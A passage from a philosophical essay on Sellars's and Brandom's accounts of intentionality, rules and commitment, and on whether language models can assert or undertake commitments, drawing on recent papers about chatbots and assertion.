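Roderick Chisholm, who had restated Brentano's thesis as a claim about language, pressed this point in an exchange of letters with Sellars. Feigl, Scriven and Maxwell (1958), in *Concepts, Theories, and the Mind-Body Problem*, published them as "Intentionality and the Mental". It was probably the first direct clash between the two candidate marks of the mental, with Chisholm defending intentionality as basic and Sellars trying to explain it by rules. Chisholm set out his position in seven propositions, which in substance are:

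1. Thoughts are intentional.
2. Linguistic entities, such as sentences, are intentional too.
3. Nothing else is.
4. Thoughts would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities.
5. If there were no thoughts, linguistic entities would not be intentional.
6. So thoughts are the source of intentionality, and nothing would be intentional if they weren't.
7. So thoughts have an important feature that nothing else has.

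Sellars rejected only the fourth. He accepted the fifth and sixth because he agreed that thoughts cause speech and that noises with no thought behind them would mean nothing. He could therefore call thoughts the causal source of intentionality. But he believed that speech comes first in the order of explanation, because we understand what it is for a thought to be about something only by comparing it with a meaningful sentence.

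Chisholm held that "Hund" means dog because German speakers use it to express thoughts about dogs. In his later paper *The Primacy of the Intentional*, he said the same of "Pferd", the German for horse. He complained that anyone who explains thought in terms of language seems to assume that the relation between "Pferd" and horses has no further explanation. Sellars would reply that statements about meaning don't report a relation.

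Tsuchiya points out in *Meaning and Intentionality* that Sellars and Chisholm both rejected attempts to reduce talk of thinking and believing to descriptions of behaviour. This made Sellars's position harder to defend. He said that the statement "'Hund' means dog" conveys information about how German speakers behave without asserting it. Chisholm could then ask what it does assert, and suspect that the answer would mention thoughts. But Chisholm mostly restated his own view that speech gets its meaning from thought, and did not show where the story of Jones goes wrong. The letters end in stalemate. To break it, Sellars would have had to explain how people can come under the rules of a language without first having thoughts about those rules.

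### How a child can come under a rule

In a 1954 paper, Sellars argued that learning a language cannot simply be learning to obey its rules, because that leads to a regress. To obey a rule, a child would have to understand it, so she would first need to know a language in which the rule is stated. To learn that language she would have to obey its rules, which would require yet another language, and so on, so she could never learn a first language.

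Sellars's solution was to distinguish obeying a rule from other ways of conforming to it. A toddler who pushes a bishop across a chessboard may make a legal move by accident. A beginner who moves her bishop diagonally because she remembers the rule is obeying it. What Sellars called pattern-governed behaviour falls between these two cases. It occurs because it belongs to a pattern, but the creature does not have the pattern in mind.

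His example was a bee that comes back from a clover field and dances. Each turn occurs because it is part of the dance, which natural selection preserved because it benefited the hive. But the bee has no conception of the dance. A small child who says "red" is in a similar position, except that her parents take the place of natural selection. They know the rule for using the word, so they praise her for saying "red" of a tomato and correct her for saying it of a banana. Through this training, her words come to fit the rule before she grasps it herself.

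Sellars separated rules about what ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but clocks can't act, so its owner ought to repair it if it's broken. Likewise, children ought to say "red" only of red things, and their parents ought to make sure they do. Unlike a clock, a child can become a teacher herself. Once she can state the rules, notice her own mistakes and correct other people's, she has duties of her own.

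Beisecker uses this to explain how thinkers can break the rules of reasoning that bind them. They may not have absorbed a rule yet, or may be breaking it deliberately. He also reverses Davidson's view that people must be mostly rational to have beliefs, and argues that they are mostly rational because others have trained them to be.

Chisholm could still object that the parents need thoughts about the rule before they can teach it. Their own parents trained them, but somebody must have been the first to grasp a rule, and Sellars does not explain how that happened. Millikan, whom O'Shea quotes, suspects that any flaw in Sellars's system lies in his treatment of linguistic rules.

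### Where a language model fits

Much of what a language model does is plausibly pattern-governed in Sellars's sense. He said such behaviour arises when reinforcement strengthens the tendencies that fit a pattern and weakens those that do not, which is also a fair description of how an algorithm trains a network. When a model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", it does not do so by accident, but it need not consult a rule of grammar either.

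It is less clear whether the rules of language explain the pattern in a network, as they do in a child. Parents correct a child for breaking a rule, whereas early training corrects a network for failing to match the text, so the network learns the text's bad inferences along with its good ones. The rules still have some influence, because people wrote most of the text and mostly followed them. But the network also picks up misprints and clichés, which no rule requires. Later training, in which judges reject answers for being wrong or badly argued, is closer to what parents do.

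A model trained only on text also makes fewer of the moves Sellars described. It can infer "This is coloured" from "This is red", but it can't look at a tomato or open a window after saying it will. Its "and"s may well be •and•s, since the role of "and" lies almost entirely within language, but its "red"s may play too little of the role of "red" to be •red•s. Many chatbots now take in pictures and operate software, which supplies some of the missing moves. Sellars gives no rule for how many are enough.

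A chatbot can also state rules, find the mistake in a student's proof and apologise for its own mistakes. The people who wrote its training text did these things too, so its corrections may be another trained pattern rather than a sign that it grasps the rules. But a child correcting her brother's grammar for the first time is probably imitating her parents, and Sellars does not say when imitation becomes a grasp of the rule.

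A researcher might also do what Jones did and posit inner episodes in a chatbot, modelled on the sentences it writes, to explain how it reaches a correct answer without writing out the steps. The theory might predict the chatbot's behaviour well. But Jones's neighbours were already thinking out loud when they spoke. If a chatbot is not thinking out loud when it writes, inner states modelled on its sentences need not be thoughts.

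The last part of the story would be even harder to repeat with a chatbot. Jones taught Joe to report his thoughts by checking each report against Joe's own behaviour. A chatbot learns the phrase "I am thinking" from text in which people report *their* thoughts, and this doesn't tie the phrase to anything happening inside the chatbot. Developers could try to train it as Jones trained Joe, but they would need independent evidence of its inner states.

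### Thinking without language

The main objection to Sellars is that infants and animals seem to think. A dog that hears a car and runs to the door appears to expect someone, and a baby who can't yet talk will look under a blanket for a toy. Sellars wrote in 1956 that all awareness of sorts, or kinds of thing, "is a linguistic affair". On that view, the dog can respond differently to cats and squirrels, but it is not aware of a cat *as* a cat. Beisecker says a follower of Sellars could credit animals with "proto-thinking", which we would understand by comparing it with our own thinking out loud. This allows that something goes on in the dog but doesn't explain what it is.

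Sellars conceded more in a 1981 paper, "Mental Events". In passages that O'Shea quotes, he wrote that some organisms make maps of themselves in their environment and locate their own behaviour on those maps. He added that natural selection can produce such organisms, as it has with bees, and that human beings are born with a primitive map-making system. He now considered "pre-linguistic awarenesses" a "perfectly intelligible" idea.

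He also argued that a representation can refer to an object and describe it without having a separate subject and predicate. In O'Shea's version of Jumblese, an imaginary language, the letter "a" stands for an object, and writing it as a capital means that the object is triangular, so "A" is a complete sentence. A state of an animal's brain might likewise refer to an object and describe it at once.

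According to Sellars, animals lack logic. He called their systems of representation "Humean", after David Hume, who explained much of our thinking by association. He contrasted them with "Aristotelian" systems, which have something that works like "not" or "all". A dog may come to expect thunder after lightning, but it can't represent that thunder *always* follows lightning.

O'Shea argues that the papers of 1956 and 1981 are compatible. When Ana sees a red cube on a table, her senses represent the cube in a way that evolved, and she also applies the concepts *red* and *cube*, which she acquired with her language. The 1956 paper is about the concepts, and the 1981 paper allows for the more basic kind of representation. This is a reasonable way to combine the two views, but in 1981 Sellars wrote of an innate ability to be aware of something *as* something, which is hard to distinguish from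 the awareness of sorts, or kinds of things, that he had earlier said depends on language.

Chisholm could have cited the later paper in support of his fourth proposition, since a bee's map represents a field of clover and bees have no language. But on O'Shea's reading, an animal's state represents something, correctly or incorrectly, only because it belongs to a system for which natural selection has fixed a normal way of working. Intentionality would then still depend on norms, though not always on norms of language, so the paper doesn't establish that intentionality is more basic than norms.

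Unlike the bee, a language model can use "not" and "all". But it is doubtful whether a model trained only on text has, as the bee does, a map on which it locates itself and its own behaviour. Sellars required such a map for any state to count as representational.

Among Sellars's successors, Ruth Millikan developed the biological half of his theory into her account of proper functions. Robert Brandom kept the other half, the space of reasons, and, as O'Shea observes, resisted the idea that natural representations underlie it.

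## Brandom: thinking as undertaking commitments

Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, developed the idea of a space of reasons into a theory of meaning and belief in his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*. He traces its starting point to Immanuel Kant. René Descartes had distinguished minds from bodies by their substance. On Brandom's reading, Kant instead distinguished thinkers from everything else by what they are responsible for. Ana is responsible for her judgement that it is raining in a way that a stone isn't responsible for rolling downhill. This distinction doesn't depend on what a thinker is made of, so it doesn't rule out a thinking machine.

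In *Analytic Pragmatism, Expressivism, and Modality*, Brandom (2014) describes the responsibility as a task. Once Ana judges that it is raining, she has to accept what follows, find reasons for her judgement, and reject whatever conflicts with it. Brandom therefore treats whole judgements as more basic than concepts, since a person can defend or retract the claim that a coin is copper but not the concept *copper* by itself.

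One of Brandom's examples is the claim that a coin is copper. Anyone who makes this claim is committed to the coin's conducting electricity and melting at 1085 °C, and gives up any right to say that it is less dense than water. Joe may think that copper melts at 500 °C, or may never have thought about its melting point, but he still commits himself to 1085 °C when he calls the coin copper. Similarly, a tenant who signs a lease takes on all its obligations, including those in clauses he hasn't read. As Brandom explains in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality* (2001), this creates a problem for any theory of content, which must explain what settles Joe's commitments if neither what he has in mind nor what he is disposed to say does.

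In the same paper, Brandom notices that obligations share some of the logical oddities that Chisholm had used to pick out the mental. A farmer can promise a neighbour a blue ox even though no blue oxen exist, and he can owe an ox without owing any particular ox. This suggests that norms might explain directedness, though salt's solubility has similar features and doesn't involve norms.

### Practical and discursive intentionality

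Brandom distinguishes two kinds of intentionality. The basic kind, practical intentionality, is the directedness of skilful behaviour. *Intentionality as a Pragmatically Mediated Semantic Relation* (Brandom, 2015) attributes to the pragmatists the idea that it consists in "a sentient creature dealing skillfully with its world". The creature perceives its situation, acts, checks the result and acts again. For example, a cat stalking a bird checks where the bird is, creeps forward, checks again, and stops when it has caught or lost it.

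Brandom also attributes practical intentionality to guided missiles, which keep correcting their course towards a target, and to the governor of a steam engine, which reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast. Neither is sentient, so practical intentionality depends on a cycle of feedback rather than on feeling. If it were a mark of the mental, both devices would have minds.

Discursive intentionality is the directedness of states with conceptual content, such as the belief that a coin is copper. A state has conceptual content if it can serve as a reason for other claims and can itself need reasons. Only discursive intentionality is normative in the full sense. A missile that misses its target fails by its owners' standards, but it has not undertaken to hit anything.

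Brandom calls creatures with discursive intentionality sapient. He uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to be awake and to feel, which people share with cats. Normativity is therefore a mark of sapience, not sentience. Like Sellars, Brandom doesn't need norms to account for sensations such as toothache. But this means we can't use his criterion to determine whether a creature feels anything.

### Keeping score

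In Brandom's theory, to make a claim is to change one's standing with other people. The speaker takes on a commitment and gives others permission to repeat the claim. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. Ordinarily, though, a speaker is entitled by default and has to give reasons only if someone has good grounds for objecting.

Brandom uses the two statuses to define three relations between claims. Anyone committed to the claim that a coin is copper is also committed to the claim that it conducts electricity. Dark clouds entitle Ana to say that it will rain, but they don't commit her to saying so. And two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. The content of a claim consists in these relations to other claims, together with its links to perception and action.

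Brandom calls tracking these statuses "scorekeeping." Suppose Ana and Joe are looking at a coin, and a metallurgist at the next table keeps score.

| Move | Ana's score | Joe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana says that the coin is copper. | Committed to its being copper, conducting electricity and melting at 1085 °C. Entitled to this by default, because she can usually recognise copper. | No new commitments. Entitled to repeat what Ana said. |
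| 2. Joe takes her word for it and adds that the coin will conduct electricity. | No change. | Committed to the same claims as Ana. Entitled to them because she is, and can refer anyone who objects to her. |
| 3. Joe holds a magnet to the coin and says that the coin sticks to it. | Still committed to its being copper. No longer entitled to this unless she can answer Joe. | Committed to its being copper and to its sticking to a magnet, which are incompatible. Entitled to neither until he gives one up. |
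| 4. Ana takes back her claim and says that the coin is steel with a thin copper coating. | Committed to its being mostly steel, sticking to magnets and conducting electricity. Entitled to this, because it explains both the colour and the magnet. | Still committed to its being copper, but can no longer rely on Ana's word. |
| 5. Joe agrees with her. | No change. | Committed to its being coated steel that conducts electricity. Entitled to both claims, the second now because steel conducts too. |

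Joe says only once that the coin conducts electricity, and he never takes it back, but his entitlement to that claim changes. His entitlement depends at first on the coin's being copper and in the end on its being steel. A record of what he said would not show this change.

Brandom thinks that everyone in a conversation keeps their own score, so the metallurgist's is not official. If Joe doesn't know that copper won't stick to a magnet, he will consider himself entitled to both claims after the third move, but the metallurgist will say that he isn't. They can understand each other without agreeing about copper, but each must be able to track both what the other accepts and what they themselves think the other is really committed to.

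This lets Brandom answer one objection to Sellars, that a meteorologist and a layman mean the same thing by "It is raining" even though they draw different conclusions from it. On Brandom's view, meaning depends on which conclusions they ought to draw, and these are the same for both. But he must then accept that hardly anyone fully grasps the meaning of an ordinary word such as "copper".

Commitment isn't quite the same as belief in the everyday sense. If Ana knows that the coin is steel and tells a buyer that it is copper, she takes on all the commitments in the first row but believes only one of them, that the coin conducts electricity. Brandom thinks that "belief" can mean either what a person acknowledges or what they are committed to, whether or not they realise it. Lying complicates this further, because what a liar acknowledges aloud differs from what she acknowledges in how she acts.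 Ana might refuse to buy the coin herself at the price of copper. Scorekeepers can record both, but they need to look at what she does as well as what she says.

### The parrot and the observer

A parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red may be as reliable as any person. Brandom accepts that the parrot and a human observer share a disposition to respond differently to different colours. He also finds such dispositions in lifeless things, such as iron, which rusts in damp air but not in dry air.

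Unlike the parrot, the observer can use the word "red" in reasoning. When Ana says that a tomato is red, she commits herself to its being coloured and is no longer entitled to call it green all over. If someone points out that the lamp in the room is red, she has to defend her claim or withdraw it. The parrot doesn't treat anything as following from "red" or conflicting with it, so a scorekeeper has no commitments to attribute to it. A listener who knows the parrot can still learn from it that something in the room is red, just as they can learn the temperature from a thermometer, but the listener, not the parrot, draws that conclusion and has to answer for it.

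Inferences also help settle what a report is about. Brandom describes a dog that salivates when a bell rings. The bell moves the air, the air moves the dog's eardrum, and a signal travels along a nerve to its salivary glands. Each later event in this chain correlates with the salivating more reliably than the bell does, because things other than a bell can also set off the later events. If the dog's response is about whatever it most reliably correlates with, it is about something inside the dog. A similar chain runs from the tomato through the light to Ana's eye. But she may conclude from "That's red" that the tomato is ripe, and this inference helps show that her report is about the tomato, since an eye can't be ripe.

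Even if a trainer taught the parrot to say "coloured" after "red", Brandom wouldn't count this as making a claim. He requires practical mastery of the word's role, which includes knowing what to give up when claims conflict. He doesn't say exactly how much mastery is enough, but that matters less for the parrot, which has almost none, than it would for a creature that had most of it.

### Why neither rules nor regularities are enough

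Brandom has to explain where these norms come from. He denies that they come from rules that speakers follow and could write down, for a reason he takes from Wittgenstein. A person can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so if correctness always came from a rule, applying the first rule would require a second one, and so on without end.

We can see the problem by adapting an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts that a coin is copper and that if it is copper, it conducts electricity. But it refuses to conclude that the coin conducts electricity until Achilles gives it a rule that anyone who accepts both statements must accept the conclusion. Achilles writes the rule down, and the tortoise accepts it too, but then asks for another rule for reasoning from the three statements it has now accepted. However many rules Achilles writes down, the tortoise will not have drawn the conclusion.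 At some point it has to know how to reason, which is different from accepting another statement. Unlike Sellars's regress, which concerned how a child could learn a first language, this one would arise even for someone who already knew every rule.

The opposite suggestion is that norms are just regularities in what people do, so that a mistake is a departure from the regularity. But as Kripke's case of plus and quus showed, any finite run of behaviour fits many rules. Brandom's example is someone who calls an echidna a porcupine, which raises the same problem as Joe taking a cow for a horse. The person's behaviour also fits the rule of using "porcupine" for both animals. To count the echidna case as a mistake, we have to select the regularity they *ought* to continue, and their behaviour doesn't determine which one that is.

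Looking at the behaviour of a whole community doesn't help. According to *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms* (Marchettoni, 2014), Brandom has two objections to theories that do this. First, they treat the community as a person who can approve or disapprove, although only its members do that, and they seldom all agree. Second, if the theorist leaves the verdict to experts, an expert is someone whose judgement has authority, which is one of the normative notions the theory was supposed to explain.

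### How attitudes are supposed to make norms

Brandom argues instead that norms are implicit in what people do before anyone states them, and that people create them by treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect. He finds the idea in Hegel, who held that norms arise when people recognise one another as responsible. In Brandom's illustration, a community lets people enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a certain tree, and beats anyone who enters without one. Even if its members have no word for permission, showing the leaf gives a person a status that nobody had before the practice began.

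Instead of being beaten, someone who enters without a leaf might lose the right to attend the next festival. Brandom calls this an internal sanction because it changes only what the offender may do. If people who attend without that right lose some further right, the norm about entering depends on the norm about attending.

On this account, people's attitudes determine what they are permitted or obliged to do, so two communities with all the same attitudes would have all the same norms. But Brandom denies that we can describe those attitudes in purely physical terms. Even a beating is a punishment only if it is bad for the person beaten, and "bad" is a normative word.

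Marchettoni thinks the attitudes are nothing but dispositions. He imagines a stream of cars whose drivers show disapproval only by sounding their horns. For each driver, we could list what makes that driver sound the horn, such as another car trying to overtake. These lists would record all the drivers' attitudes without using any normative words. He believes the same can be done for internal sanctions, such as the loss of a right, because we can expect others to behave differently towards someone who has lost one. Hattiangadi also sees nothing in Brandom's account beyond dispositions.

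However, a driver may sound the horn at the wrong car, or by accidentally leaning on the steering wheel. The list must either include these cases as things the driver disapproves of or exclude them as mistakes, and to exclude them we need to know what the driver was *supposed* to be reacting to. Brandom accepts this. People can be right or wrong to treat a performance as correct, so he thinks there are norms, though not rules, all the way down.

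### Whether the account is circular

Treating something as correct seems much like believing that it is correct, and belief is what Brandom set out to explain. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) describes the challenge as identifying these attitudes without tacitly relying on their content.

Brandom himself uses this standard against other theories. A soldier ought to march north-west if his sergeant has ordered him to, and Joe ought to drive Ana to the airport if he has promised to. But Brandom points out that orders and promises already have content, so we can't use them to explain what content is.

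The hut is meant to show that Brandom's own account meets the standard, since people can beat an intruder without any beliefs about correctness. But they have to be beating him *for* entering without a leaf. Suppose he also trod on the chief's foot as he came in. To know which offence they are punishing, we need to know what they took him to have done, and this looks like a question about their beliefs. We could instead look at whom they have beaten on other occasions, but any finite series of beatings fits many rules. Gideon Rosen's objection, as Marchettoni reports it, is that a description of the community without normative terms can't determine which behaviour a norm requires, while one that uses them assumes what it was supposed to explain.

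How much this matters depends on what we wanted from the theory. Brandom never promised to build norms out of things without norms, and he can reasonably claim to have shown how several normative notions, including belief and meaning, fit together. But he doesn't explain how norms first arose among creatures that had none. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls his chapter on their origin one of the most unsatisfactory in the book. In his 2001 paper, Brandom even grants that Millikan's biological norms involve "no covert circularity", because we can understand what a heart is for without mentioning anybody's thoughts. His own social norms don't clearly have this advantage.

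### Whether everyone can be wrong

Brandom wants his theory to allow that a whole community can be mistaken, which seems to conflict with the idea that people's attitudes create norms. If everyone believed that copper melted at 900 °C, for example, they would all be wrong. For some norms, though, a community plausibly can't be mistaken. If everyone in the community treats the leaf as required, then it is required.

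He starts with the individual scorekeeper. When Ana keeps score on Joe, she distinguishes what he takes to be true from what is true. She can draw the same distinction for a whole community, including herself. If there had never been any people, "There is copper under this hill" could still have been true, but "We believe that there is copper under this hill" could not. The two sentences are incompatible with different things, so on Brandom's own theory they differ in content, however widely people agree.

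Marchettoni objects that this doesn't establish norms independent of what individuals hold to be correct. Brandom has shown that each scorekeeper must distinguish being right from seeming right. But every verdict about who is right still comes from some scorekeeper, and no scorekeeper's verdict is final.

Brandom can reply that the practice of using the word "copper" includes the metal. People who work with copper melt it, measure the temperature and change their minds when the result surprises them. If they all believed it melted at 900 °C, they would be wrong by a standard they already accept. This answer is good for copper but less helpful for sums that are too long for anyone to work out, where people can only check one calculation against another. So Brandom can explain how a community could be wrong about a metal more easily than he can explain what makes it true that its members mean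 plus and not quus.

### Infants and animals

Brandom distinguishes sentience from sapience, and by this distinction infants and animals are not thinkers. A cat waiting at a mousehole has practical intentionality. But if Ana says the cat believes there is a mouse behind the wall, she is using concepts that she has and the cat lacks. Brandom therefore regards the cat's belief as derived, and reserves original intentionality for communities whose members keep score on one another. Searle would have said that the cat's hunger and its interest in the mouse had original intentionality.

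The verdict seems harsh, because the cat would wait at the hole whether or not anyone described what it was doing. Brandom can say that the waiting is the cat's own and that only the content "there is a mouse behind the wall" comes from Ana. He could add that nothing the cat does settles whether it is waiting for a mouse, for food or for something small that moves. But philosophers found the same indeterminacy in the frog, and many of them concluded that an animal's content is coarse but still its own.

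The pragmatists from whom Brandom took the feedback cycle would not have drawn the line where he does. By his account, they saw a continuous scale from a predator's skill to a physicist's theories, with learning at every point. The philosopher Carl Sachs keeps two levels but makes the lower one normative too. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his book, Sachs finds norms of perception in the bodily habits with which a perceiver approaches objects, and holds that these make us responsible to the world and not only to one another. A cat that misjudges a jump would then fail by its own standard. Sachs's proposal fits our ordinary view of animals better, but he has to explain why a habit sets a standard, since Brandom's argument against regularities seems to apply to habits too.

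Infants differ from cats because they grow into scorekeepers. Long before a toddler can give reasons, her parents may respond to her saying "hot" by asking how she knows, or by telling her that the stove has been off all day. If attitudes were enough to create statuses, her parents could make her a thinker just by treating her as one, and an owner could do the same for a parrot. Brandom avoids this by requiring mutual recognition. The toddler becomes sapient as she learns to hold other people to what they say, for example by telling her father that he can't have finished the biscuits, because he is holding one.

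## Whether a machine can undertake commitments

In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, a lecture that later became a chapter of his book *Between Saying and Doing*, Brandom (2007) asked whether a computer could learn to make claims and answer for them, as a toddler can. He accepted conversation as the test of sapience. If nobody could tell a machine from a human speaker, however long they talked and whatever the topic, he saw "just no point" in denying that the machine was really talking, and therefore thinking. Searle had designed the Chinese room to show that a machine could pass such a test without understanding what it said.

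### Building talk out of simpler abilities

People who argue that machines can think have usually said that thinking consists in manipulating symbols according to rules, which computers can do. Brandom thought the important question was whether an algorithm could build the ability to think out of abilities that someone might have without it, which has nothing to do with symbols. We can ask the same question about any ability. Long division can be built this way, because a child who can multiply and subtract but has never divided can do it by following a fixed procedure that tells her when to do which. Wiggling a finger probably can't, since people don't do it by doing something else.

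The question about talking is whether an algorithm could produce it by combining abilities that something unable to talk might have. Without that restriction, the answer would be trivially yes, because talking itself could be one of the abilities combined.

Brandom doubted that a machine could undertake commitments because of how people have to update their other beliefs when they change their minds. When Ana discovers that her copper coin is really steel, she has to revise her beliefs about its melting point and price, but not her beliefs about the weather. Every speaker needs this ability, because nobody could understand a claim without some idea of what else it would change. The ability is demanding because what a new belief changes depends on everything else the person believes. If Ana was going to sell the coin to pay for a holiday, the discovery even affects her holiday plans.

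Having a language makes it harder to update beliefs, because it lets people describe endless relations between things. Brandom borrows an example from Jerry Fodor, who stipulated that every particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. When the fridge comes on, the floor under Ana becomes a floor made of fridgeons. Similarly, when the oldest inhabitant of Provo, Utah, dies, Joe may come to have the same eye colour as the new oldest inhabitant. Neither change gives Ana a reason to stop trusting the floor, or Joe a reason to doubt that he will see better with his glasses on. If they had to check all their beliefs against every such change, they would never finish.

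They can't solve the problem by ignoring such properties for good, because any of them could matter to some inference. Someone working out Fodor's electricity bill would want to know how long the floor had been made of fridgeons. Speakers therefore have to tell, for each inference, what they can ignore. Brandom's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can talk must be able to ignore countless facts, such as facts about fridgeons, when they don't matter to the inference at hand.
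2. Nobody can ignore a fact that they could not have attended to.
3. Only someone with a language can attend to facts like these.
4. So only someone with a language can ignore them in the required way.
5. So we have no reason to expect that an algorithm could build this ability out of the abilities of things that can't talk.

The last step is doubtful, because an algorithm can produce an ability that none of its component abilities includes. A child who can't divide can't work out remainders either, but multiplication and subtraction are all she needs to learn division. Brandom says in a footnote that his point is partly that "we have no idea at all how" an algorithm could sort the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, and he admits he has no conclusive argument.

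### Algorithms and training

The argument might seem to show that infants can't learn to talk, since they too start without language. Brandom answers that people can acquire an ability by training even if no algorithm could build it from simpler ones. A trainer prompts the learner, the learner responds, the trainer reacts, and the learner becomes disposed to respond differently next time. People who can draw horses can perhaps learn in this way to draw a friend's face, but it doesn't follow that an algorithm could combine simpler abilities into drawing a face. We can in principle work out by reasoning alone whether an algorithm can build one ability out of others, but we have to try training a certain kind of creature to find out whether it will work.

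Brandom's lecture does not discuss language models, so applying his argument to them goes beyond what he claimed there. They are awkward for him because they belong on both sides of his contrast. They get their abilities from a cycle of prompt, response and correction, and nobody wrote a rule telling them to ignore fridgeons. But a trained model produces each token by a fixed series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, usually followed by a random choice among the likelier tokens. A device that can't talk could perform any one of these steps. So if a language model can talk, an algorithm can combine abilities that non-talking devices have into the ability to talk, and people found that algorithm through training.

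Brandom's contrast may still hold, since it concerns how something acquires an ability, and an ability that a pupil acquires by training may also break down into steps. But his doubt about machines depended on the assumption that the ability to talk can't be broken down this way.

He could reply that language models don't yet pass his test. The leading ones reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, but he set no limit on the length or topic of the conversation. If a chatbot said that a floor made of fridgeons was still safe, that would also prove little, because its training text probably includes philosophers' discussions of fridgeons. A better test is a long conversation in which someone mentions a guest's nut allergy in passing and an hour later asks for a menu. If chatbots handle such cases badly, they are bad at updating. But that would revive the claim that no algorithm could do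 it only if the failures persisted however much the models improved.

He could also reply that talking takes more than ability. In *Making It Explicit*, a commitment is a status that people have because others recognise them as having it. Someone might have all the skills of a judge without being a judge, and a machine might likewise say everything a speaker says without being bound by any of it. Several recent critics of chatbots make this argument.

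### Following rules or only conforming to them

When scientific papers began listing ChatGPT as a co-author, *Nature* and two professional bodies objected that such systems "cannot take responsibility" for their output. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, reads them as allowing that ChatGPT could still contribute to science, and argues that the two positions are inconsistent. On an inferentialist view such as Brandom's, words get their meaning from rules of inference, and something that can't answer for breaking those rules isn't following them, so it isn't using language.

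A computer may be disposed to draw the right conclusions, but Sambrotta holds that this is only a regularity. Finding the rules written inside the machine would not help, since each rule would need another rule for applying it, which is the regress Wittgenstein described. The paper's title adapts Wittgenstein's remark that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of.

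Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, applies the same distinction to training. A parent who corrects a child treats her as having made a commitment and expects her to put the mistake right, but training a model only changes which words it tends to produce after others. Sambrotta calls the model's sentences "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody undertakes a commitment by producing them.

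The 2023 paper makes this argument harder to use. If looking inside Ana's mind can't show which rule she is following, then finding statistics inside a model can't show that it is following none. The difference between them would have to lie in the model's dealings with other speakers.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that in conversations between people and models, only the people decide whether an output is correct, only they answer for what happens if someone acts on it, and the output counts for something only if one of them takes it up. Fenoglio calls these conditions "structural rather than empirical" because they depend on a participant's position in a practice rather than on their behaviour. Better models would therefore make it more tempting to treat a model as a speaker, but they wouldn't change the conditions.

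Suppose an engineering firm uses a chatbot to check calculations, and the chatbot objects that a beam is too thin. Fenoglio would say that the objection counts only if an engineer takes it up. When Joe objected that Ana's coin stuck to a magnet, by contrast, his objection counted whether or not she accepted it, and she lost her entitlement until she could answer him. If the firm's rules require engineers to answer every objection from the chatbot before going ahead, its objections have much the same effect as Joe's. Fenoglio could reply that the rules belong to the firm and that people enforce them. But Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position of their own. If they could, the asymmetry between people and models is a fact about how people currently treat models, and it could end without any change in the models.

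### Assertion by degrees

Other philosophers find more in common between chatbots and speakers. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) discuss assertion, the act of stating that something is so. They point out that a chatbot seems to switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. People who complain about its "hallucinations" object to falsehoods it presents as facts, but not to falsehoods in a story they asked for. Unlike a thermometer or a recorded message, a chatbot will also usually defend and explain what it has said, avoid contradicting it in the next sentence, and take it back when someone shows it was wrong.

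Williams and Bayne also take the objections seriously. An asserter arguably has to understand the words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what listeners think, and be subject to the norms of assertion. One way round these requirements is to say that a chatbot speaks for somebody else. Philip Nickel compares it to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says in the shop. But the father knows what he told her to ask for, and usually nobody is responsible for a chatbot's particular sentences in this way. Mallory suggests instead that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot would then differ from a calculator only in being a better prop for the game.

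Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when her mother asks about her day has perhaps not quite asserted that she went to the zoo, but she has done something similar. She has some of an asserter's abilities and lacks others, or has them only in part. They think this is also true of chatbots, though chatbots have a different mix of abilities. For example, a chatbot comes much closer than a toddler to understanding the norms of assertion.

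Sambrotta rejects this proposal, arguing that models respond only to norms about which words occur together and so lack even a partial grasp of the norms of inference. This argument overlooks later training, in which judges may reject an answer because its reasoning is bad. A more serious difficulty for the proposal is that abilities come in degrees more easily than obligations do. If a chatbot half-asserts that a mushroom is safe to eat, it is unclear whether the chatbot owes anything to a reader who eats one. The problem hardly matters for a toddler, because nobody relies on what she says about mushrooms and her parents expect her to grow into a full speaker.

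Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, start from the theory of meaning. They argue that Brandom's account suits language models better than theories on which language mirrors the world, since models generate text without consulting the facts it describes. It also lets their outputs have meaning without requiring any intentions. For the normative side of the account, Arai and Tsugawa point to training on human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. It does this by minimising

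−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ is the score of the preferred answer, *r*₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the reward model learns which answer people preferred, whether or not either was right. Arai and Tsugawa similarly propose that truth, for language models, rests on consensus. Brandom, however, wanted to allow that a whole community could be wrong about copper. Even if a model's words get their meaning from their place in a network of inferences, it doesn't follow that the model has undertaken a commitment by producing them. A parrot's "red" also has a rich inferential role, because people reason with the word, but the parrot doesn't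 undertake a commitment by saying it.

### Sanctions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. In their view, a model trained only to predict text has no outputs with that function. Further training for correctness may supply the function, but it does not make the model open to sanction.

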